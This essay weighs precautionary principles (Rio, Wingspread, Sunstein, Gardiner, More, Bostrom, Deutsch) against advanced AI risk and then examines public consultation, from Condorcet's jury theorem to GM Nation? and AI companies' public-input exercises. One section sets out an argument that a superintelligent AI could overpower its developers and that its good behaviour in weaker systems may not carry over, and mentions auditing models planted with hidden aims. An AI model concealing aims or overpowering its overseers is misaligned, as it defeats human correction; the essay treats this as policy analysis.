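Anthropic's old commitment to stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk put the burden of proof on the company. Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about who should bear that burden, usually in debates about the precautionary principle. Different versions of the principle require very different things.

### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

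The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from citing a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This version is weak because it removes only one excuse for doing nothing, covers only cost-effective measures, and doesn't tell governments what to do.

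In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not mention cost. The participants complained that governments gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left the victims to prove which product had hurt them.

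Under the Rio wording, a government could not use the lack of proof that AI is dangerous as its reason for not requiring AI developers to report accidents. Under the Wingspread wording, a developer would have to show that a model was harmless before releasing it, and METR's review suggests that Anthropic could not yet rule out misalignment. A bill in the US Congress comes close to the Wingspread approach. According to Human Progress, a website run by the libertarian Cato Institute, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt construction of new AI data centres until strong national safeguards are in place.

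Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely that is. They base this duty on the human right to life and on precaution, which they argue is a general principle of international law. Other lawyers dispute whether the principle binds states at all. Even if it does, a duty to regulate could mean anything from a register of large models to a ban.

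### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version of the principle. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because companies and voters sometimes demand certainty before they will pay for protection. The strong version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Sunstein objects that "it leads in no direction at all".

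1. The strong version forbids any course of action that might do serious harm, unless someone can show that it won't.
2. Doing nothing about a hazard might do serious harm.
3. Regulating it might also do serious harm, by withholding a benefit, pushing people towards a more dangerous substitute or making them poorer.
4. So the strong version forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

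One of his examples is arsenic in drinking water, where a regulator who looks only at worst cases will find them whether or not the rules are tightened. The American government was considering cutting the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. At worst, arsenic allowed under the old limit might have been killing more than a hundred people a year, though the new limit might save as few as five. The new limit would also cost over $200 million a year. Some researchers estimate that regulation causes one death for every $7.25 million or $15 million spent on it, because people have less money to spend on staying healthy. On those figures, the rule might cause between 13 and 28 deaths a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that small water companies would close, leaving families to dig wells with even more arsenic in them.

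Sunstein doesn't vouch for these estimates, which economists dispute. His argument requires only that they could be right, because the strong version of the precautionary principle treats possible harms as decisive. He thinks people overlook this problem because they notice some risks more than others. Newspapers are likely to report that a new drug poisoned a patient, but they usually don't report the death of a patient who was waiting for regulators to approve a drug. If AI research produced a cure ten years late, the people who died because of the delay would be just as hard to notice.

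The objection defeats any rule that counts every possible harm without weighing them. It is less effective against the Wingspread statement, which also requires an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". But someone who follows that instruction is comparing risks, so the decision depends less on who bears the burden of proof. Sunstein would match the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm leads to research, stronger evidence to public disclosure and stronger evidence still to controls. Casper and colleagues similarly argue for starting with rules that produce evidence about AI.

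### Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to this kind of objection in a 2006 article, *A Core Precautionary Principle*. He started from maximin, the decision rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following this rule everywhere would be foolish. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would pick the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

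Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, most of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

His everyday example is buying house insurance. The owner can't say how likely a fire is, a fire could ruin her, and she will hardly miss the premium. The conditions also meet Sunstein's objection that the principle forbids everything, because they keep it from applying in most cases. It would not apply to arsenic, for example, where people care about the money as well as the lives.

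Other philosophers doubt that Gardiner has found the core of precaution. Mariam Thalos argues in *There is no core to precaution* (2009) that no single rule sums up the varied habits that keep navigators safe. Lara Buchak accepts that worst cases deserve extra attention, but for a different reason. She argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that people may reasonably give more weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. If she is right, a government could be cautious about AI without first showing that the probability of disaster is unknown.

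### Does advanced AI meet the conditions?

Disagreement about probabilities is not the same as ignorance of them. The 170-fold gap between the two groups' final estimates in the 2023 forecasting project therefore doesn't by itself satisfy the condition about probabilities, although that condition looks the easiest to meet. A government that puts the chance between 0.1% and 20% already has a reason to act, because even 0.1% of eight billion lives is eight million. It can weigh that figure against the burdens of a precaution without using maximin.

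There is more disagreement about whether the danger is realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that one writer calls this condition the "anti-paranoia requirement", since no society can guard against every disaster that somebody imagines. Druzin and colleagues stress that experts agree the risk from AI is above zero, but that is too low a bar, because the same is true of almost anything. Their better evidence is a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This suggests that the danger isn't fanciful, although Pinker and others still think the extinction scenarios are. The condition also introduces a rough judgement of probability, which Gardiner's principle was supposed to avoid.

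Almost everyone agrees that extinction is unacceptable. But the principle also requires that the worst outcome of restraint be tolerable, which is disputed. In a 2023 article for Time, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that states be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Maximin alone might still favour that policy, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but Gardiner's version would not, because nobody could call nuclear war an acceptable minimum.

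Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, find the same problem in climate policy. Rawls imagined one person making a single, final choice between two well-defined options. Real policy involves many governments with vague options, and their precautions may carry catastrophic risks of their own. A "pause" in AI is similarly vague, since it could last six months or a century and bind one country or all of them.

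The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A person dying of cancer doesn't regard a possible cure as a luxury above some secure minimum. The condition is more plausible if restraint only postpones the gains, since a ten-year delay loses far less than extinction would. But about 60 million people die every year, and AI might have saved some of those who die during the delay.

Gardiner's principle therefore supports a halt to advanced AI only for someone who already believes that a halt would be fairly safe and that the lost benefits would be small. It gives wider support to precautions that sacrifice very little, such as guarding a model's weights against theft.

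### The case for going ahead

In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which grew out of a meeting organised by his Extropy Institute, the philosopher Max More started from the value of the freedom to innovate and argued that the "burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures." He thought advocates of precaution imagined the worst about new technologies while assuming that restrictions were harmless, and that they ignored natural dangers such as infection and famine. He argued that if earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, people would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

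More would allow restrictions where a harm is both fairly probable and severe, provided that the measure is proportionate and has a date for review. He ranked threats with irreversible effects above those with temporary ones, but he also ranked immediate threats above distant ones and more certain threats above less certain ones. An AI catastrophe would be irreversible, but it is uncertain and perhaps distant, so his ranking does not show how much priority it deserves.

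The Wingspread group and More both want a process open to everyone the decision might affect, and both want decision-makers to consider doing nothing. They disagree about which side should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, and an open process can't settle that by itself.

Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy, defines "permissionless innovation" in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) as the idea that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society. He adds that most people who use the phrase mean only that governments should give innovators more room and not rush to regulate. Because the definition makes an exception for compelling cases of serious harm, Alexander could accept it and still argue that the case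 against racing to build superhuman AI is compelling.

Thierer argues mainly from history. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars at the start, when all were very risky. They became safer because people tried things, failed and made improvements. In *Bucking the ‘mother, may I?’ mentality*, he makes the broader claim that wisdom and resilience come from experience, including mistakes.

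### When trial and error works

After an air crash, investigators recover the wreckage and work out what failed, and airlines then correct the fault in the rest of the fleet. This works only if someone notices the failure, traces its cause and can still change the design. Kant's people learning to walk and Popper's reformer taking small steps depend on the same conditions. Many harms from AI can be corrected this way. If criminals use a chatbot to defraud pensioners, a bank can find out how they did it and block the method, but a failure that killed everyone would leave no one to learn from it.

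An error can also be permanent without being fatal. If a company releases open weights and later discovers that they help people make weapons, society survives and learns from the mistake, but no one can recall the weights. A dictatorship that used AI to detect every conspiracy against it might last indefinitely.

The past success of trial and error is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study the record, so the record contains only survivable errors, however dangerous technology really is. This problem does not arise for smaller disasters, because survivors would remember them. For example, no invention has accidentally killed a tenth of humanity, and people would know if one had.

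But people don't have to suffer the largest possible failure to learn about it. Car makers use dummies in crash tests, and nuclear engineers study near misses. Thierer's method can work for a technology capable of catastrophe if the technology's small failures come before its large ones and resemble them.

### Bostrom's urn and Deutsch's reply

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

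If each major discovery carries the same risk of destroying civilization, the chance of survival falls toward zero as discoveries accumulate. Suppose the risk is 0.1% per discovery. The chance of surviving a thousand discoveries is then 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving five thousand is under 1%.

The British physicist David Deutsch argues that the danger falls with each beneficial discovery instead of staying the same. Human Progress quotes him as saying that "every white ball you take out and have reduces the number of black balls". A vaccine technology, for instance, may turn a future plague from a catastrophe into a nuisance. The table shows the effect if the first discovery has a 0.1% chance of being fatal and each discovery lowers the risk of the next.

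| Fall in risk with each discovery | Chance of surviving 1,000 discoveries | Chance of surviving 5,000 | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | under 1% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Deutsch could be right that a civilisation can keep making discoveries forever and probably survive. Whether he is right depends on how fast protective knowledge reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Some discoveries may create new technologies that could destroy civilisation, such as an AI model that beginners could use to learn how to grow a virus. The order of discoveries also matters, because a vaccine developed after a pandemic saves fewer people than one developed before it.

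Deutsch also argues that restraint is itself risky, because a species that stops learning will eventually meet a danger it doesn't know how to survive. He points out that a winter night in Oxfordshire would kill a person without clothing or other technology. People survive there because earlier generations learned to build and heat houses. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago wiped out about three-quarters of all species, none of which had the knowledge to deflect it.

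This is a strong argument against stopping permanently but a much weaker one against a delay. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the total risk of extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a ten-year pause would add a risk of roughly 1 in 100,000. A pause would do more harm if it delayed protection against dangers that people create, such as engineered pandemics. Bostrom himself suggests slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which uses Deutsch's point about white balls without assuming that every discovery helps.

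### Easy nukes and an open society

A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and expensive plants can produce. Physicists discovered this fact about nature, but they might have discovered something else. In his main thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments would try to suppress the secret and control the materials, but glass, metal and batteries are easy to get.

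Suppose one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, out of hatred, madness or the hope of extortion. That would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If the police stopped 99% of them, 80 would still succeed. Ordinary policing, which punishes most offenders after the crime, could not protect any city for long.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. He does not claim to know that this is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If individuals could easily make nuclear weapons, one response he considers is policing that could catch nearly everyone who planned to use them before they acted. His extreme example is a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear, with software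 that alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. For states that might race to build or use a devastating weapon, he considers a system of global governance that would be strong enough to stop any of them.

Both remedies conflict with an open society. Mill wanted people to be free to argue against the authorities, but few would plan a protest while wearing a microphone that the authorities could listen to. Critics would find it harder to expose the system's mistakes, and no foreign country could serve as a refuge or show that another policy works better. Tabarrok worries about government mistakes when nobody is outside the government's control, and this worry applies most to a world government. Bostrom acknowledges that these powers could produce a lasting tyranny. In Gardiner's terms, Bostrom's remedies might not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

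Bostrom could reply that an open society does not help people killed by a home-made bomb. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, most people would probably accept surveillance they now find intolerable. But that is more a reason to prepare for particular dangers than to watch everyone in advance. Inspectors have limited the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, without a world government, and nine states have the weapons today. Laboratories that make DNA to order could similarly screen customers' orders. Such controls work only when a dangerous technology needs something scarce. Frontier AI still needs many advanced chips, although people who only want to run a model can avoid that obstacle if its weights are open.

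### One chance with superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be a black ball. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building it with methods like today's will cause human extinction, partly because trial and error would fail.

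1. Developers can study and correct an AI system safely only while it is too weak to overpower them.
2. A system strong enough to overpower them will have options that weaker systems never had, so good behaviour in the weaker ones may not carry over.
3. Nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and it won't do so automatically.
4. So the first real test of any safety method will come on a system that could kill everyone, and a failure there will leave nobody to try again.

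They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve if it fails in flight. They want governments to impose a worldwide ban on developing AI the way companies do now.

Human Progress likens this fear to the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft, in which scientists discover things they should have left alone, and treats it as hostility to knowledge. The comparison does not answer any of the four steps. The website's better argument comes from Deutsch, who regards the danger of AI as the danger of people. It adds that any general intelligence should be able to discover moral truths. That would count against step 3, but a system could know what people value without caring about it, as a skilled fraudster does.

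Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan deny that one system is likely to gain that much power suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They expected adoption to lag decades behind invention in fields where mistakes can kill people. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI transformative but argues that how fast people and organisations can change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. The paper recommends many defences against AI's risks, of which training AI to have the right aims is only one, and calls resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of them.

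Resilience is valuable whichever side is right, since hospitals that can work without computers are safer from criminals as well as from rogue AI. But it answers the one-chance argument only if the harm is limited enough for somebody to recover. Slow institutions may delay the use of AI in medicine, but they would not necessarily delay a system acting without permission, and they could also be slow to build the defences. Step 2 of the one-chance argument has a gap, because the change from weak to strong systems may be gradual. Developers could then see dangerous tendencies in systems that can do some damage but cannot defeat everyone. METR judges that current models pose a low risk mainly because their abilities are limited, which suggests that there is still time to look for these tendencies.

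In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) criticise writers at both extremes for treating the course of AI as fixed and so narrowing the choice of policies. They compare a statement by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve every material problem. Yet the institute's statement also includes the idea of an "off switch", a means of stopping AI development before it gets out of hand. Governments could prepare one without deciding to use it, by tracking advanced chips and agreeing how to inspect data centres. This would preserve the option of stopping while giving up much less than stopping now would, but it would also give governments a power they could abuse.

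Yudkowsky and Soares should become less worried if researchers could reliably predict from weaker models how stronger ones will behave. In one possible test, one team would plant hidden aims in some models and a second team would try to find them without being told where to look. Success would be the strongest evidence if the second team's method kept working as models became more capable and better at recognising tests. Yudkowsky and Soares could always object that no such test involves a real superintelligence. But if they dismissed every result for that reason, no test that people could survive would count as evidence against their view.

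Kapoor and colleagues should worry more if hospitals, power companies and armies began handing important decisions to AI within months, if AI systems began to design better successors with little human help, or if an AI-driven attack did great damage despite good preparation. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study self-improving AI, the spread of AI and the obstacles that slow its effects. The speed at which defenders repaired the security flaws that AI systems found in autumn 2026 would be a useful early measure. But if Kapoor and colleagues are wrong about superintelligence, the clearest proof could come too late to act on. Evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares could build up gradually as stronger models continued to behave well, though only if somebody built those models.

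## Broad consultation and who is asked

A few companies and governments will decide whether anyone builds those stronger models. Those who want more people to take part in the decision have three reasons, which a simpler case illustrates. Suppose a government plans a dam that would flood a village. The villagers may know that the hillside slips in wet years, so asking them could improve the decision. A fair hearing would also make the decision more legitimate, by giving them and their neighbours more reason to accept the result if they lose. And the government owes them a hearing out of respect, because they would lose their homes, even if they can teach the engineers nothing and have no power to resist.

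Whom a government should consult depends on why it is consulting. If it wants a better decision, it should ask people with useful knowledge, who may be as few as three farmers. If it wants legitimacy, it must ask everyone who will have to live under the decision. If it wants to show respect, it should give priority to those who stand to lose most.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and *philosophe*, published his jury theorem in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes such results as the technical core of the case for democracy as a way of finding right answers. Condorcet's version assumes that a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It also assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

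If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 0.6³, or 21.6%, of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one of them. The advantage grows with the size of the group, as long as each voter is right more than half the time.

| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
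|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 51% | 35% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 74% | almost 0 |

The last column is awkward for supporters of democracy. On an unfamiliar technical question, a common misunderstanding could easily push the average voter's chance of being right below 50%, and a larger electorate is then more likely to choose the wrong answer.

Even a little copying can also make the majority much less accurate. Suppose the 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time sometimes copy the same, equally accurate commentator. If each voter copies him on one question in ten, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to about 91%. At one in five it is 74%, and at three in ten it is 62%, hardly better than a single voter's. Once voters copy him more than about one time in six, the majority usually repeats his mistakes, and adding more voters makes this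 more likely.

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that a shared influence does not automatically destroy independence, and that deferring to an opinion leader can sometimes help. That is plausible when the leader knows much more than the followers. But most people learn about frontier AI from the same few companies' announcements and the journalists who report them, so a thousand opinions about it may reflect far fewer separate judgements.

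The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. It could apply to whether a given model can help a beginner make a weapon, but less easily to how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research.

Consultation can improve a decision even without a vote. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government stopped farmers from selling their sheep. Its scientists expected the problem to pass in about three weeks because clay soils bind caesium. But the hills have acid, peaty soils, which do not, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that they had also warned that an experiment with penned sheep would fail because hill sheep lose condition in pens. The scientists later abandoned the experiment. When officials consult people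 for their knowledge, finding those who have it matters more than asking many people, but officials may not know in advance who they are.

### Everyone who might be affected

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the most influential account of how discussion can make rules legitimate. Under his discourse principle, set out in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. In such a discussion, anyone may speak and question any claim, and people give way only to better arguments.

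Habermas's principle requires rules that everybody could accept, and a philosopher might try to work out alone what those are. Habermas distrusted this, because people are bad at guessing how a rule looks to somebody in a very different position, and he wanted real discussions as far as possible. No real discussion meets his conditions, however, so the principle is more useful for criticising a procedure than for certifying one. If some users could never accept a company's rules for its AI model on reflection, that counts against the rules even if a majority likes them.

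"Everyone it might affect" is harder to define. Political philosophers call the question of who belongs to the deciding group the boundary problem. A group cannot settle it by voting, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on what the group decides, and even on which options it considers, which complicates the common proposal to include everyone affected.

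1. The people a decision affects include those it would have affected had it gone the other way.
2. Nobody knows before the decision which way it will go, or which proposals someone will put on the agenda.
3. So the group must include everyone whom any possible decision could affect.
4. For a group free to decide almost anything, that means almost everyone in the world.

If the villagers talk the government out of its dam, for example, it might build a nuclear plant near a foreign border instead, so the people across that border also have an interest in whether the dam is built. Goodin did not think that anyone could run a government by giving everyone with such an interest a say. He also considered alternatives, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders who cannot vote in it.

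A narrower rule would consult only those who must obey the decision. Only Americans would then be consulted on an American AI law, even though a disaster it failed to prevent could kill people in Kenya. The narrower rule fits legitimacy quite well, since people abroad don't have to obey the law, but it fits respect poorly.

Future people are a harder case, since the decision may affect them most and no one can ask them. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, by the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, mentions that proxies could represent them. Wales has had an official with roughly this job, the Future Generations Commissioner, since 2016. On AI, a proxy would face the unusual difficulty that both sides appeal to future generations. People who want to halt superintelligence cite the generations that extinction would prevent, and people who want to hurry cite those that would grow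 up without disease. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, argues that at some point we must stop viewing democracy as adding up interests and view it as a search for the right answer. That seems correct here, because a proxy has no votes to count and can only argue about what would be good for people who do not yet exist.

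### Who sets the question

Even when the right people are consulted, whoever chooses the question can strongly influence the answer. Stirling and Mayer (2004), in *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*, made this complaint about experts and genetically modified crops. A panel asked whether a crop is safe cannot easily answer that it would prefer a different kind of farming. The usual consultation methods differ a good deal in how easily they allow such an answer.

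| Method | Who takes part | Who sets the question | Does the answer bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample meant to match the population | The pollster or the client | No |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually about 50 to 150 people, chosen partly by lot, who hear evidence over several weekends | Usually the government or parliament | Rarely |
| Consensus conference | A panel of about 15 lay people, who question experts | Organisers choose the topic, and the panel chooses the questions | No |
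| Open meetings | Whoever turns up | The organisers | No |
| Referendum | All voters who wish to take part | Usually the government or parliament | Sometimes |

Organisers can combine these methods by giving a small group time to study a question and then holding a public vote. In 2016 the Irish parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens to consider the country's constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects. The assembly recommended liberalising the law, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed in a binding referendum. Lay people rarely have a binding role in scientific questions, although the citizens' board that reviewed genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976–77 came close to having one.

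### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003, Britain held one of the largest consultations on a new technology. Protesters had been destroying trials of genetically modified (GM) crops, and the government's handling of "mad cow" disease had damaged trust in official science. On the advice of a commission, the government sponsored a public debate called GM Nation?, alongside expert reviews of the science and the economics, before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. According to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006), the government pledged to consider lay views as well as those of its expert advisers.

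Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe how the GM debate worked. The organisers began in November 2002 with nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, most of whom had no previous involvement in the subject, and used their concerns to frame the debate. Over six weeks the following June and July, they held six large meetings, which about 1,000 people attended. Councils and other large organisations hosted about 40 more, and local groups held over 600. Around 20,000 people attended at least one meeting, and more than 36,500 filled in a questionnaire. As a check on these volunteers, the organisers recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population, who met twice, two weeks apart, and read about GM in between.

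The campaign site GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) reprints part of the official findings. Of the respondents, 54% said it would never be acceptable to grow GM crops in Britain, while 2% would accept them in any circumstances. Only 8% were happy to eat GM food.

The biotechnology industry replied that public meetings do not represent public opinion. The organisers had looked for signs of a coordinated campaign and found few. In a sample of 200 answers, only three people had copied out the same list of questions, and 69% of all respondents had never been to a meeting about GM before the debate. But people who feel strongly can volunteer without anyone coordinating them. South-west England, for instance, has 8% of the British population but supplied 22% of the questionnaires.

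The evaluators tested this by commissioning a survey just after the debate ended, with some questions that closely matched the debate's. Interviewers questioned 1,363 people in their homes, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and about two in five did neither.

| Agreed that | Debate questionnaires | Representative survey |
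|---|---|---|
| Too little is known about the long-term effects of GM food on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could help developing countries | 13% | 56% |

The volunteers' answers therefore reflected the country's worries fairly well but were a very poor guide to whether it saw any benefits. A minister could have used the questionnaires to list public concerns, but not to estimate how many people would accept GM crops. John Whittingdale, speaking for the Conservative opposition, nevertheless told Parliament the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed growing them commercially.

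Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that the 77 recruits became more worried about the risks of GM as they learned more, and also more convinced of some of the medical benefits. They wanted to delay GM crops, while just over half of the 36,500 volunteers wanted to rule them out for good. This counts against the assumption, common among scientists at the time, that people oppose a technology because they do not understand it. The evidence is thin, though, because the group was small and chose much of its own reading.

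*Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), a report by the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, called the debate a missed opportunity and blamed the government for giving it too little money and far too little time. The scientific and economic reviews came out too late for participants to use. Participants also had to discuss how GM crops affect wildlife without the results of the government's own field trials, the largest experiment anyone had run on that subject.

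The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the decision on 9 March 2004. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, records that she opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape in the trials and accepted one GM maize in principle, with conditions. She based this mainly on the trials' findings about wildlife. When Whittingdale asked what the point of the debate had been, she answered that nobody had meant it as a referendum. Three weeks later Bayer, the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain, decided against growing it. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) quotes the company's complaint that the conditions and delays had made the crop "economically unviable".

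The volunteers thus got roughly what they wanted, but it is hard to attribute this to the debate. Rowe and colleagues judged its influence minor and found no clear sign of it in the policy. Some of Beckett's plans matched what people had asked for, such as a code to keep GM and ordinary crops apart, and compensation from the GM industry for farmers who lost money. An advisory commission had also recommended the code, so the government might have adopted it without the debate.

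### Companies ask the public

AI companies have run smaller exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran *Collective Constitutional AI*, which asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles Anthropic uses to train its models. Participants proposed 1,127 principles on an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on them. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible. Researchers trained a small model on each version, and the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias and was about as capable. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

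OpenAI's attempt was more international. The company's Model Spec describes at length how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

1. The researchers wrote prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer, with four possible answers to each.
2. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings.
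3. An AI model ranked the same answers according to its reading of the Model Spec.
4. Where the two rankings differed most, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Spec.
5. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

On prompts that OpenAI had chosen, participants agreed about 80% of the time with one AI model's rankings of how well answers fit the Model Spec. They disagreed most about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure does not mean that four people in five approve of the Model Spec, which participants did not have to read.

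OpenAI's researchers acknowledged most of this. They noted that they had not shown participants the final proposals, that nobody had weighed one principle against another, and that so much automation might weaken the exercise's legitimacy. They also required participants to read English, and about a third of the participants lived in the United States. A thousand people chosen at random worldwide would include about 40 Americans and 180 Indians.

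Both companies looked for principles that most people shared. Anthropic's participants split over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so neither answer went into the public constitution. Looking for shared principles is a sensible way to write rules for a product that everyone uses, but it helps less with the questions on which people most want a public voice, because they have no shared answer. Neither company asked whether it should build more powerful models at all.

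Governments can ask that question, and the United Nations has given them a place to discuss it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and a panel of 40 scientists to inform it. All 193 member states can take part, along with companies, academics and campaigners. The Dialogue covers far more of the world than either company did, but delegates speak for their governments, which may not have consulted their people. It cannot make binding decisions, and its remit excludes military AI.

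### What the polls of autumn 2026 measure

Polls reach people whom no company or delegate would have chosen to consult. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

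With majorities this large, a government has public support to act, and politicians who assume American voters want AI as fast as possible are wrong. But the polls don't show what the government should do. A person may think AI is moving too fast because it threatens her job, her children's schooling or the human race, and each worry calls for a different law. Neither question mentioned the drawbacks of slowing down, and someone who is "somewhat concerned" about extinction may also think it very unlikely.

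The polls also cannot show whether the danger is real. On Condorcet's assumptions, agreement among 73% of a large sample would be almost conclusive, but respondents who have all read the same alarming or reassuring articles are not judging independently. The polls are much better evidence about legitimacy than about risk. Even as evidence about legitimacy, they are limited because they cover only one country, and surveys find people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI than Europeans and North Americans.

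### The Statement on Superintelligence

One widely signed proposal would give public opinion a formal role. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably. The signatories include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Soon afterwards, thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reported 32,214 signatures.

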